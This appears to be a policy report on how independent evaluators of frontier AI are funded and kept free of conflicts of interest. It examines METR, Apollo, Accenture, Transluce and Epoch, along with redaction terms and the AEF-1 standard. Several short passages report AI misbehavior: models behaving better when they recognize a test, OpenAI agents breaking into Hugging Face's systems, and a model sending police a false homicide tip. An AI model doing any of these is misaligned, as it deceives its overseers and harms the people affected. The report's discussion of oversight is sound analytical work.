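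Voluntary testing is already uneven in this way. *Frontier AI Auditing* found in January 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic had continuing relationships with outside evaluators, while Meta, Mistral and xAI took part less consistently. A levy set by law would solve the problem as the audit levy does, at least for companies within the law's reach. American lawmakers have moved toward requiring evaluations but not toward paying for them from a common fund. Kalkar and colleagues list an Illinois law of July 2026 that requires yearly outside audits of large frontier developers from 2028, and a California law of September 2026 that sets up a system for recognizing evaluators but doesn't require anyone to use them.

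Who runs the fund matters as much as who pays into it. Koivula and Tlaie want an independent nonprofit to run it, with the Frontier Model Forum convening the founders and providing the first money. They cite the AI Safety Fund as a precedent, but it had already lost its separate manager by the time they published.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* discusses a body modeled on FINRA, the industry-funded organization that polices American stockbrokers. FINRA's rules require more public members than industry members on its board, but the article warns that public members can develop their own conflicts of interest over time. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that, because there are so few companies to check, the government could run the assessments itself, perhaps faster and more independently. That would end the companies' influence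 over evaluators' pay but leave evaluators open to the kind of political pressure that the audit board has faced.

Weil (2026), in *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, prefers to require developers to buy liability insurance. An insurer that hires a lenient evaluator risks its own capital, so it has a reason to want an accurate evaluation. This is attractive for ordinary accidents but weaker for catastrophes, where the damage could exceed anything the insurer would have to pay. Koivula and Tlaie also see a role for insurers, but they expect the systemic and global nature of AI risks to make this difficult without strong liability laws. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes payment by insurers or regulators as promising, but recommends research before anyone settles on a model, because there is little evidence.

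The Gujarat results suggest that any such fund should assign evaluators to companies, preferably at random among those qualified, and pay a second team to repeat a sample of the tests. Repeating a test is harder with AI than with wastewater because companies update their models often and evaluators disagree about methods, so the second team would need the same model version and access as the first. The money should also arrive automatically, at a rate fixed in law, so that nobody can pressure the fund through a yearly budget approval.

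Even a well-designed fund would leave companies in control of access. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that evaluators who need to see a company's next model may avoid findings that could keep them from being invited back, and paying them from a pool does not change that. A levy would have to come with a legal duty to let evaluators in. Gujarat had such a duty, and the regulator could cut off the water and electricity of a factory that filed no audit. About 30 percent of the factories in the experiment still filed none in a typical year, some because they disputed that the rule applied to them.

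## METR: refusing money from AI companies

METR, a nonprofit evaluator in Berkeley, California, takes no money from the AI companies it assesses. Unlike an evaluator paid from a common fund, it charges no fees, so no company can punish it by withholding payment. But it needs their permission to study unreleased models and internal data. Its work at Anthropic in 2026 showed how far refusing company money can protect an evaluator that depends on company access.

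METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, measures what AI agents can do on a computer, from small code edits to research projects. More recently it has studied whether agents might act against their developers' wishes and whether anyone would notice.

### What METR refuses and what it accepts

A refusal policy works like a funding cap set at zero. It is easier to follow than a 15 percent limit because nobody has to calculate shares of income every year, but deciding what counts as money from an AI company is hard.

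METR states on its About page that it has not accepted funding from AI companies and cannot accept donations "made by or at the direction of frontier AI company employees." An engineer at Anthropic therefore can't donate to METR, either directly or by telling a charitable fund that holds her money to do so. METR relies on gifts from foundations, individuals and Britain's AI Security Institute, plus a small contract with the European Union's AI Office.

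METR does accept free tokens, the units of text by which AI companies bill for the use of their models. It uses them for evaluations, research and engineering. Its About page calls the tokens "significant" but gives no dollar value.

METR has a separate conflict-of-interest policy for its staff and their personal ties. METR promises to reduce conflicts where it can and to disclose the rest in its reports. The policy uses the same reasonable-outsider test that Bak-Coleman applied to donors. That test is stricter than asking whether a connection actually changed a finding, which outsiders can rarely establish.

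The ban on donations is narrower, covering the companies' employees but not their former executives or outside investors. METR's supporters include Schmidt Sciences, the philanthropy of Eric Schmidt, whose family foundation also funded New America. Outsiders can't use the donor list to check that METR keeps to the ban, because METR names more than a dozen supporters and then adds that there are "many others."

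### How the ban became stricter

METR began as ARC Evals, a team inside another nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center. According to METR's *Updates*, it became a separate organization in December 2023. By then the team had tested early versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. In 2024 METR explained that those tests were informal pilots and that nobody should consider either model audited.

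In 2025 METR still said only that it had not accepted payment from the leading AI companies for running evaluations. It took donations from their employees, as long as the donors were not senior decision-makers and such gifts made up less than half of its funding. That cap was loose, since on a budget of $20 million, employees could have given almost $10 million. Donors who held shares in the same company might all have stopped giving after a harsh report, and METR would have had trouble replacing that much money.

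METR has since stopped accepting any donations from employees of AI companies. The decision was expensive because OpenAI and Anthropic were moving toward listing their shares, which would give many of their employees far more to donate.

The ban also makes hiring harder. METR told potential donors in 2025 that recruiting was the main limit on its work, because it competes for staff with AI companies, whose pay was soaring. An evaluator that charged companies for its work could pass the cost of higher salaries on to them, but METR has to raise that money from donors.

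In August 2026, METR reported about $71 million in commitments over the previous six months. It might have raised more if it accepted money from AI companies, or less, since some donors probably give because it refuses. The figure does show that an evaluator can turn down AI companies' money and still pay its staff, at least while philanthropists are this interested in AI.

METR's board can repeal the ban and no outsider could stop it, so the ban's protection is the embarrassment that repeal would cause. That embarrassment would do METR real harm, because companies, journalists and governments use its reports on the understanding that the companies did not pay for them. A donor could strengthen this protection by writing the ban into a grant agreement, so that METR would have to return the money if it changed the rule.

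### A public disagreement in spring 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic published a risk report arguing that its Claude Opus 4.6 model was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. The argument relied partly on an internal survey about how staff used the model. In May METR (2026) replied, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." METR thought the survey had too few respondents and its questions were too coarse. It also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one.

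METR did agree that the risk was very low. It based this on evidence from outside Anthropic's report, including its own evaluations and the lack of any public sign that the model had automated a whole field.

METR published the review in a way worth copying. Anthropic planned to revise its report in response, so METR wrote a second version of its review to cover the expected changes. It released both versions, listed the differences between them and recommended the first. This let readers see what had changed after the company responded, which they can't do when an evaluator publishes only a final text.

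The episode shows that METR was willing to criticize a company whose cooperation it needed. It doesn't prove that METR did so because of its ban on company money, since a paid evaluator might have been just as blunt.

### What the companies could remove

A company that gives an evaluator confidential information usually keeps a contractual right to redact it from the published report. The terms of this right varied considerably across three METR publications from 2026: the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a September summary of tests on Claude Mythos 5.1, and the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

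| | What METR worked from | What the company controlled | What METR could tell readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report, May | Non-public evidence from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI | Release of its own non-public evidence, and whether to stay in the exercise | Whether missing information mattered, for companies that stayed |
| Mythos 5.1 summary, September | Scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, an interview and ten working days of access to the model | Anthropic could review and edit METR's draft | That Anthropic had this opportunity and METR approved the final text |
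| R&D assessment, November | Eleven weeks of work at Anthropic, with internal data and about 15 interviews | Anthropic could redact anything non-public | That Anthropic had redacted material, and whether METR's findings depended on it |

The Frontier Risk Report, a pilot, examined whether AI agents working inside the four companies might go rogue. METR stated that, except where it noted otherwise, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions.

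The bigger flaw was that a company could leave the exercise without the public hearing about it. If five companies had joined and one had quit after reading an unflattering draft, the published report would have looked the same as it does now, with four companies and an accurate statement about redactions. There is no sign that this happened, but under those terms there wouldn't be any sign if it had. A company that can leave unnoticed loses nothing by threatening to leave, and an evaluator that wants to keep everyone in has a reason to soften its draft.

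The terms for Mythos 5.1 look worse than they were. METR's summary appeared in Anthropic's system card, the document a company publishes about a new model, and companies normally edit their own documents. METR also explained the arrangement in a "note on independence" at the top of its copy, where it stated that nobody had paid for the work. Still, readers can't tell which sentences Anthropic changed.

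### Working inside Anthropic

On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access." Such a team is an embedded evaluator, which works inside the company with some of an employee's access. Anthropic said it can't publish everything that bears on safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors, so it would let evaluators see the evidence and publish their reasoned conclusions.

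EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six received company equipment and a place to work. News coverage emphasized METR's freedom to publish. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) correctly reported that the company had no veto over the team's conclusions. But Anthropic could still require METR to redact some sensitive material, and the extent of that power became clear within three weeks.

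METR began working at Anthropic on August 12. By October 29 its staff had done the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time over that period, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment but used free tokens from Anthropic, mostly to analyze data.

METR wanted to know how much faster Anthropic was improving its models now that AI did much of the research. It concluded that Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks was probably about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

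Part of the evidence was an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on this index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4. To explain the difference, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later gains, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the speed-up, but called this estimate very uncertain.

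Readers can examine and dispute the benchmark estimate, but much of the other evidence is hidden from them. At the top of its assessment, METR disclosed that Anthropic had "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative." Anthropic said it wanted to keep confidential information from speeding up other AI developers. METR added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and warned that some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what they hid.

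Anthropic's reason is plausible, because a detailed account of what makes its research faster would help competitors, and faster competitors could make AI development more dangerous. But the same information could worry regulators and investors, and Anthropic alone decided which passages its stated reason covered. METR could describe the cuts but not overrule them.

The right to disclose redactions still made a difference. If Anthropic had been able to cut the evidence silently, the assessment would have looked complete. Instead, the redactions drew attention, and one commentary was titled *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Every cut now causes a company some embarrassment, so it has a reason to cut less. This is a milder version of the house buyer's forfeit, since the company can accept the embarrassment and cut anyway.

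### A gap between two versions of a report

On the same day, METR published a second paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold for automated research.

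METR's access to the private version of Anthropic's August risk report proved useful. In the public version, Anthropic had written that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2." In the private version, Brinsa recounts, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall."

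Using figures from the private version of Anthropic's report, METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a 1.97-fold speed-up. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than the public report's "less than two." Both wordings were accurate, but the public one would have left readers too confident that Anthropic was safely below the threshold. Nobody outside the company could have noticed this without seeing the private report, and Anthropic did not stop METR from publishing the comparison.

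Most people heard about the assessment through short news stories. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), which carried an Associated Press report, attributed the finding to "an independent monitoring group." When the best evidence is secret, readers have to rely on that description, so both METR's ban on company money and any personal tie between METR and Anthropic matter more.

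### The evaluator who might have joined Anthropic

METR disclosed that one of the evaluators on the November assessment was in talks with Anthropic about a job. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) points out that the assessment's official checklist still showed "No" under conflicts of employment, because the industry standard behind it covers only evaluators who work for the company at the time of the assessment. It doesn't cover pending offers or recently ended jobs.

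Bak-Coleman's other METR example is Tom Cunningham, who left OpenAI for METR and then worked on the Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI. The report's checklist did not mention his earlier job. Bak-Coleman notes that medical and scientific journals routinely ask authors about the past few years, and that one leading journal asks about the past 48 months.

METR deserves credit for disclosing more about the job talks than the checklist required. But disclosure was supposed to be a fallback for conflicts that METR could not remove. A reasonable person would question the impartiality of an evaluator who hopes to be hired by the company under review, and on such a small team one person's judgment counts for a lot. METR could instead take that person off the assessment when the talks begin, or require evaluators to wait a year or so before joining a company they have assessed. A waiting period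 would make it harder for METR to hire, because researchers would have to give up some of their best job prospects to work there.

### The case against METR as a check

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that AI companies admit embedded evaluators such as METR, and compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. A few days later, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concluded that it is not.

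Gyges put the most weight on personal ties. METR had written that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it worked out of a research center that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with comparable ties to a client would have to step aside. Gyges also traced family and grant connections between Anthropic and METR's early funding.

Another objection was the difference in size, since METR had about 35 employees and Anthropic had thousands. A second was that refusing cash while accepting tokens worth millions of dollars does not make METR financially independent, because tokens are the main thing AI companies sell. The last was that Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes, whereas a bank can't expel its supervisors. Gyges thought that METR's staff would know this and behave accordingly.

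METR has conceded much of this. In 2024 it said it had never claimed to provide "meaningful oversight or accountability" to AI companies. It also suggested that the companies' willingness to share information limited outside evaluation more than METR's size did. When it published its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR admitted that it had to take many of Anthropic's answers on trust and that its methods would not withstand a company trying to game them. So Gyges's argument applies mainly to Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors, which METR's record doesn't support. Gyges replies that METR should have publicly rejected the comparison.

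The November papers weaken the prediction that METR would avoid offending its host. In them, METR said publicly that Anthropic might have crossed its own warning threshold, that the company's wording was less informative than it could have been, and that most of the best evidence was missing. An evaluator worried mainly about its next invitation would have softened at least one of these statements. But all three came from a single assessment, made while Anthropic was publicly asking for more outside scrutiny. A company that felt threatened by an evaluator's findings, or that had new leaders, might react very differently.

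Gyges is right that 28 weeks of one person's work is too little to supervise a company of thousands. A small team can examine a few questions well if it picks them itself. METR can hire more people with its new money, but that won't give it the power to stay if a company wants it to leave.

### Cash, tokens and access

Company money, free tokens and access differ in how easily METR could replace them. If a company stopped providing free tokens, METR could use its donors' money to buy tokens at the normal price, at least for models on public sale. METR should publish the value of its free tokens so that readers can judge whether losing them would hurt. METR could not replace access to an unreleased model or to Anthropic's private data, because only the company that owns them can provide it.

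Refusing company money therefore removes one threat almost entirely, because Anthropic can't cut METR's salaries and nobody at METR has to bring in Anthropic's next contract. The ban also makes METR's findings easier to believe. Anthropic seems to see the appeal. According to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026), it said that pooled or government funding would be better than its own payments to Accenture.

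Anthropic has also said that evaluators should not be "operationally" dependent on the company they evaluate. METR's embedded team does not meet this condition, because it works in Anthropic's offices, on Anthropic's equipment and with data that Anthropic supplies. Anthropic has pledged to work with outside evaluators, but it could drop METR and still keep the pledge by relying on Accenture or SecureBio, another nonprofit it works with.

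An older refusal policy shows what METR's is missing. The magazine publisher now called Consumer Reports started in 1936 with a rule against advertising, so that no manufacturer could punish it for a bad review. Readers' subscriptions pay for most of its testing. It also refuses free samples and buys the products it rates, usually through anonymous shoppers.

Manufacturers went to court instead. In 1988 the magazine rated the Suzuki Samurai, a small off-road vehicle, "not acceptable" because it tipped over in tests. Suzuki sued in 1996, and the two sides settled in 2004. No money changed hands, and the magazine did not withdraw its rating. Suzuki could make the review expensive to defend, but it had no advertising to cancel and could not stop the magazine from buying another car to test.

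Consumer Reports has become slightly less strict about refusing money, because it now earns commissions when readers buy through shopping links on its website. It still publishes harsh ratings and controls how it gets the products it rates.

METR can work like this only with models that are already on sale. It has measured the abilities of many public Claude models, and it could keep doing so as an ordinary customer if Anthropic ended its special access, unless the company also closed its accounts. But some of the most serious dangers may arise inside the companies, from models that have not yet been released or never will be, and customers can't buy access to those.

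A law requiring companies to give evaluators access would solve the problem most directly. Until there is one, METR can use its bargaining power, because companies that want public credibility need an evaluator people trust. It could refuse to join any project that a company can leave without announcing it publicly. It could also ask each company to give several months' notice before ending access, and to let METR finish and publish the work in progress. A company could still end access, but that would no longer stop a report it disliked.

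## Evaluators paid by, or housed inside, AI companies

Other evaluators are less strict than METR about refusing company money. Apollo Research, a British organization that studies whether AI models secretly work against their developers, asks companies to pay the market price for its tests. Anthropic will pay for its evaluation by the consulting firm Accenture. Transluce, a nonprofit lab, charges OpenAI nothing but accepts donations from people who work at OpenAI and Anthropic. In the autumn of 2026, all three agreed to work inside the companies they evaluate, where they depend on those companies for access as well as money.

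### The case for charging

*Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (Apollo Research, 2025) explains why Apollo charges its clients. Apollo wants AI evaluation to become an established industry and thinks evaluators should be paid fairly for their work. Until a better arrangement exists, it generally asks clients for fair market value.

An evaluator that charges companies for tests can hire more people when they order more, while METR has to persuade donors first. And a donor who gives millions because she expects AI to cause a catastrophe may be disappointed by a report that finds little danger. Kalkar and colleagues warn that political and ideological conflicts of interest are harder to identify and contain than financial ones, which evaluators can manage through disclosure and recusal.

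Apollo relies on four rules to keep its clients' money from affecting its findings:

- It takes no work for which the pay depends on the outcome.
- It takes no other grants or investments from organizations that it evaluates or expects to evaluate.
- Anyone with a financial interest in an organization stays out of Apollo's evaluation of it.
- It turns down work that would misrepresent its research.

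The ban on side grants is the most useful of these, because a company could otherwise reward a friendly evaluator with a gift that has no visible connection to any report. Charging the market price also helps, because an evaluator that undercharged, as many of Gujarat's pollution auditors did, would have to cut corners.

The rule on pay covers one contract at a time. Suppose an evaluator charges $1 million a test and a company orders four tests a year. The evaluator still earns $1 million for a harsh report, but it may lose $4 million the following year if the company goes elsewhere. Apollo's rules do not address this risk or limit the share of its income that can come from one client.

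An evaluator that lives on fees can't easily replace a lost client, because there are only about five frontier AI companies. METR's refusal to charge them is therefore safer while philanthropists are willing to pay. But philanthropy may not be enough to fund the yearly outside audits that Illinois will require from 2028, which will need far more staff. Kalkar and colleagues recommend that legislators make companies pay for evaluations without letting them choose the evaluator. That would keep the advantages of charging and remove the evaluator's worry about being hired again, as a pooled fund would.

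### FrontierMath

A sponsor can cause trouble for an evaluator without changing any results, as Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found. In November 2024 it released FrontierMath, a benchmark of original problems written by research mathematicians. The best models at the time solved under 2 percent of them. On December 20 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25 percent, and around the same time Epoch disclosed that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark.

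Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known this. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, explained the next month that Epoch's contract had kept it from disclosing the partnership until around the launch of o3. He said Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and their solutions, and its promise not to train models on them was only verbal.

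Nobody has shown that OpenAI broke the promise, but outsiders had to take its word. When Epoch tested the public version of o3 in April 2025, the model solved about 10 percent of the problems. The gap between this result and OpenAI's is not evidence of cheating, because OpenAI had tested a different version with more computing power on a different selection of problems. An independent test in December would have given readers a reliable figure months earlier.

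Epoch kept OpenAI as a sponsor but promised to tell contributors more clearly, from the start, who was paying and who would see their work. It also set aside 50 problems for which OpenAI would receive the questions but not the solutions. For a harder set of 50 problems in 2025, it disclosed OpenAI's role and kept the solutions to 20 of them from the company. Withholding solutions lets anyone compare a model's scores on problems whose solutions its developer has with its scores on the rest. If the model does much better on the problems whose solutions its developer has, it may have learned the answers.

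The most damaging clause in Epoch's contract kept the deal itself secret. It prevented the mathematicians from deciding whether they wanted to work for OpenAI and readers of the o3 announcement from judging the score.

### Why evaluators moved inside

Until 2026 most outside evaluators tested a nearly finished model shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why this misses some of the worst dangers. A model can do harm from inside a company long before its release. For example, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during internal testing, so a test of the finished model would have come too late. The danger also depends on how well the company monitors its models, which an outsider can't learn by querying one of them. Models can also recognize a test and behave better than usual.

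*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes two pilots that came before the companies' promises. In March one METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring its AI agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses. That summer METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face breach. They could not query the model involved, and they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that often made mistakes.

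In September Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators, and on September 12 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised them "employee-like access" too. Later that month OpenAI published principles for assessors, including that they give the company time to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) welcomed the pledges but warned that the assessments might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if companies ignored their findings.

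Companies also made commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) describes the approach President Trump has endorsed as voluntary, with companies regulating themselves, and perhaps each other, without formal government monitoring. The administration has since asserted more authority than this description suggests. After Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had sent a false tip about a homicide to the Philadelphia police, the White House said that reporting such incidents was "not optional."

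A company may risk more by breaking a promise to the White House than by breaking one made on social media, because the government can cause the company trouble in many ways. But evaluators and the public can't enforce the promise, and a president who loses interest can let companies break it.

### Accenture and Anthropic

Anthropic announced the first paid arrangement on September 18. Accenture's evaluators will work inside Anthropic, attacking its newest models, assessing whether the models behave as intended and testing the safeguards. Stanciuc reports that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic will pay for the evaluation directly because, it said, the pooled or government funding it would prefer doesn't exist yet.

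Accenture's annual revenue is around $70 billion. Even if Anthropic's entire $1 billion went to Accenture in fees, it would bring in $200 million a year, or about 0.3 percent of that revenue, far below a 15 percent funding cap. Accenture could afford to lose the contract, unlike a small evaluator. But the partners whose careers depend on the account may still go easy on the client, as at Arthur Andersen.

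The larger problem is Accenture's other business with Anthropic. Accenture is the biggest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. In December 2025 the two companies set up a joint business group to help other firms adopt Claude, and Accenture planned to train about 30,000 of its staff on it. A damning report could therefore embarrass Accenture in front of clients it had advised to buy Claude. Both companies benefit from these ties, which may be harder to give up than a consulting contract.

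A five-year horizon could help if Anthropic had to keep paying after a bad report, since Accenture would not have to win the work again each year. But an expectation to invest is weaker than a duty to pay, and Anthropic could make its commitment much more convincing by publishing the conditions under which it may end the contract early.

### The four agreements at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, announced agreements with four organizations:

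- Six people from Apollo will spend four months at OpenAI examining whether its models try to subvert human control, and whether OpenAI would notice. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains that this includes checking whether training rewards such behavior.
- Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, will help monitor and debug training. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers.
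- METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. It will choose its own priorities within that run.
- Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing the tests that OpenAI uses to detect deception and similar behavior in its models.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the pilot's terms in unusual detail. OpenAI pays no fee but covers computing and supplies devices and desks. Each Transluce employee who takes part needs OpenAI's approval, and OpenAI may screen them for conflicts of interest as well as security. Transluce can ask for more access during the work, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions.

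Transluce controls the text of its report, but OpenAI sees it first and can ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce also may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though it will examine at least one such model. This is a serious gap, because the case for putting evaluators inside a company rests largely on the dangers of models that the public can't test. The complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

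Apollo's redaction terms are similar, according to passages quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable, and Apollo can explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal and how it limits the conclusions.

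Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was switched off for a weekend. If the logs show the gap, Apollo can report it. If Apollo can't find the logs and OpenAI won't confirm the story, Apollo can only tell readers that the company declined to confirm a statement. OpenAI's concern is reasonable, since one employee may be mistaken and a published error would be hard to correct. But it could have addressed that concern by letting Apollo print the claim alongside the company's denial.

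Employees may also hesitate to talk. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee OpenAI has not pre-approved contacts Apollo's team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organizations seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that it expects to deepen the relationships over time, and that the industry has no standards for such work yet.

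In October, Koch (2026) argued in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that recent firings at OpenAI exposed the risks of self-policing. Whatever the reasons for those firings, an employee who has just watched colleagues leave may not want to be the source of an unfavorable finding.

Mowshowitz was glad that OpenAI had voluntarily chosen credible partners, but he concluded that the program does not meet Altman's pledge. Transluce agrees that its access is not comparable to an employee's. A company that has made two promises can choose to cite the one it has kept. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the Accord, and Mowshowitz noticed that it did not mention the stronger promise from September.

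### What the evaluators' own standard requires

The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of outside evaluators that Transluce founded and chairs, published a standard called AEF-1 in December 2025. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, describe it as a test of whether a particular evaluation had enough access, resources, freedom of analysis and openness about methods. Evaluators answer a checklist and publish it with their results. Three of the standard's requirements concern independence:

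- The company under evaluation may not have organizational or financial control over the evaluator.
- The evaluator must publish and follow a conflict-of-interest policy.
- The evaluator must clearly disclose potential conflicts, including a competitor's shares in the evaluator and staff who also work for the company or a direct competitor.

On September 18, 2026, the day Anthropic announced its deal with Accenture, the AI Evaluator Forum published an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, with stricter conditions for evaluators working inside companies. More than 100 people signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics. The table compares the letter's conditions with the autumn's agreements.

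| What the signatories want | How the agreements compare |
|---|---|
| The company does not own or govern the evaluator, has no other significant business with it and pays nothing that depends on its findings | Transluce takes no fee from OpenAI. Accenture has a great deal of other business with Anthropic |
| Companies use several evaluators and let them say where they disagree | OpenAI has four, but gave them mostly different questions |
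| Redaction has a time limit and protects only critical interests, such as security, privacy and intellectual property | OpenAI can ask Transluce to remove any non-public information |
| Evaluators can speak directly to the company's board | Transluce can take concerns to the Safety and Security Committee |
| The company does not retaliate, and the evaluator can count on its funding after an unflattering report | Transluce's published terms do not mention retaliation |
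| Access matches that of highly privileged employees | Transluce's does not |

The condition about other business matters most for paid evaluators. Apollo's ban on grants and investments covers part of it, but a company could still buy other services from an evaluator at a fair price and threaten to stop buying them. The condition about funding is harder to satisfy. An evaluator can't be confident of its income after a harsh report if the company it criticized decides whether to renew the contract.

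### Bak-Coleman's objections

In the second part of his critique, published on December 3, Bak-Coleman called AEF-1 "Swiss cheese." He complained that it runs to about 19 pages without using the large body of research on conflicts of interest, while the committee that sets the rules for medical journals needs about one page. His opening example describes conflicts that no question in the checklist would catch. Two siblings start an AI company with their father's money. The brother gives his shares to his sister and leaves to set up an evaluator, which their father's charity funds. While he is evaluating the company, she offers him a job.

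The objection about recent and future employment, which METR's job talks illustrated, is the strongest because the remedy is simple. Another of Bak-Coleman's examples is Luke Hewitt, who consulted for OpenAI and contributed to its safety document for GPT-4o before coauthoring a Transluce report evaluating the same model. This doesn't show that the report was biased, but readers would have learned of the connection from a question about the past four years. Cooling-off periods would help address the concern about future jobs. Charnock and colleagues suggest them mainly to protect companies' secrets, and OpenAI's protocols for its four assessors include them.

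Bak-Coleman also objects that a competitor is allowed to control an evaluator as long as the evaluator discloses the competitor's shares. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and Goodfire is working inside OpenAI. Nothing public indicates that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire or even that it still owns the shares. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Bak-Coleman draws a comparison with American heart doctors' guidelines, under which a panelist with ties to a rival manufacturer may join the discussion but can't vote on the recommendations concerned. An AI evaluator could follow the same principle by letting such a person run tests but not write the conclusions.

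The rules on relatives cover shares that a spouse or dependent owns directly, but not the sister's shares in the example. A longer list of relatives would close that gap, but it would not cover friends and former colleagues, who are common in a field this small. An evaluator could reasonably ask its staff about close friendships and move the people concerned to other work, but excluding everyone with a friend at Anthropic might leave too few qualified people.

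AEF-1 also imposes a general duty to disclose potential conflicts, which is broader than its checklist. That duty protects readers only when the evaluator is as conscientious as METR was about the job talks. A less careful evaluator could answer "No" to every question and appear just as independent. The forum concedes in its letter that "far more work will be necessary." But Transluce, which leads the forum, is also one of the organizations held to the standard. American auditors likewise largely wrote their own rules until the Enron scandal.

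Disclosure does not answer the objection that evaluators need companies to invite them back. Adan and colleagues provide some evidence of how much this kind of dependence matters. In their study of 12 African evaluation projects, groups that designed their own tests but relied on others for computing or access to models never had more than partial independence. This evidence is only suggestive, because the scoring already counted control over those resources as part of independence. Their distinction between grants and computing credits is still useful, because an evaluator normally controls a grant for as long as it lasts, while a company can withdraw free computing at any time.

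Bak-Coleman's remaining objection is that an evaluator's donors may hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Transluce's own rules deal with part of this.

### Transluce's independence policy

Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* bars funding that would give a donor editorial control or put a subject off limits. It allows donations from AI companies and their employees, as well as paid evaluations, but requires Transluce to disclose them and to publish each year what share of its revenue comes from these sources. Transluce has not yet carried out a paid evaluation. Staff who work for an AI company, or who have a significant financial interest in one directly or through a spouse or dependent, can't evaluate that company's models. Transluce itself holds no shares in AI companies.

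In 2025, unrestricted donations from OpenAI employees made up 6 percent of Transluce's revenue, and those from Anthropic employees made up 32 percent. These figures are high, though few organizations in the field publish theirs. The 38 percent total is within METR's old limit of half, but METR would now refuse all of it. The Anthropic share alone is more than twice the 15 percent that concerns European audit regulators.

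The pilot at OpenAI therefore creates a conflict of interest that a simple test for company money would miss. Nearly a third of Transluce's income came from people at Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival. Many of them probably own Anthropic shares and might gain from a report that damages OpenAI, though there is no sign that they have asked for one. Transluce's policy will require it to disclose funding from competitors' employees alongside its findings, so readers can at least take it into account.

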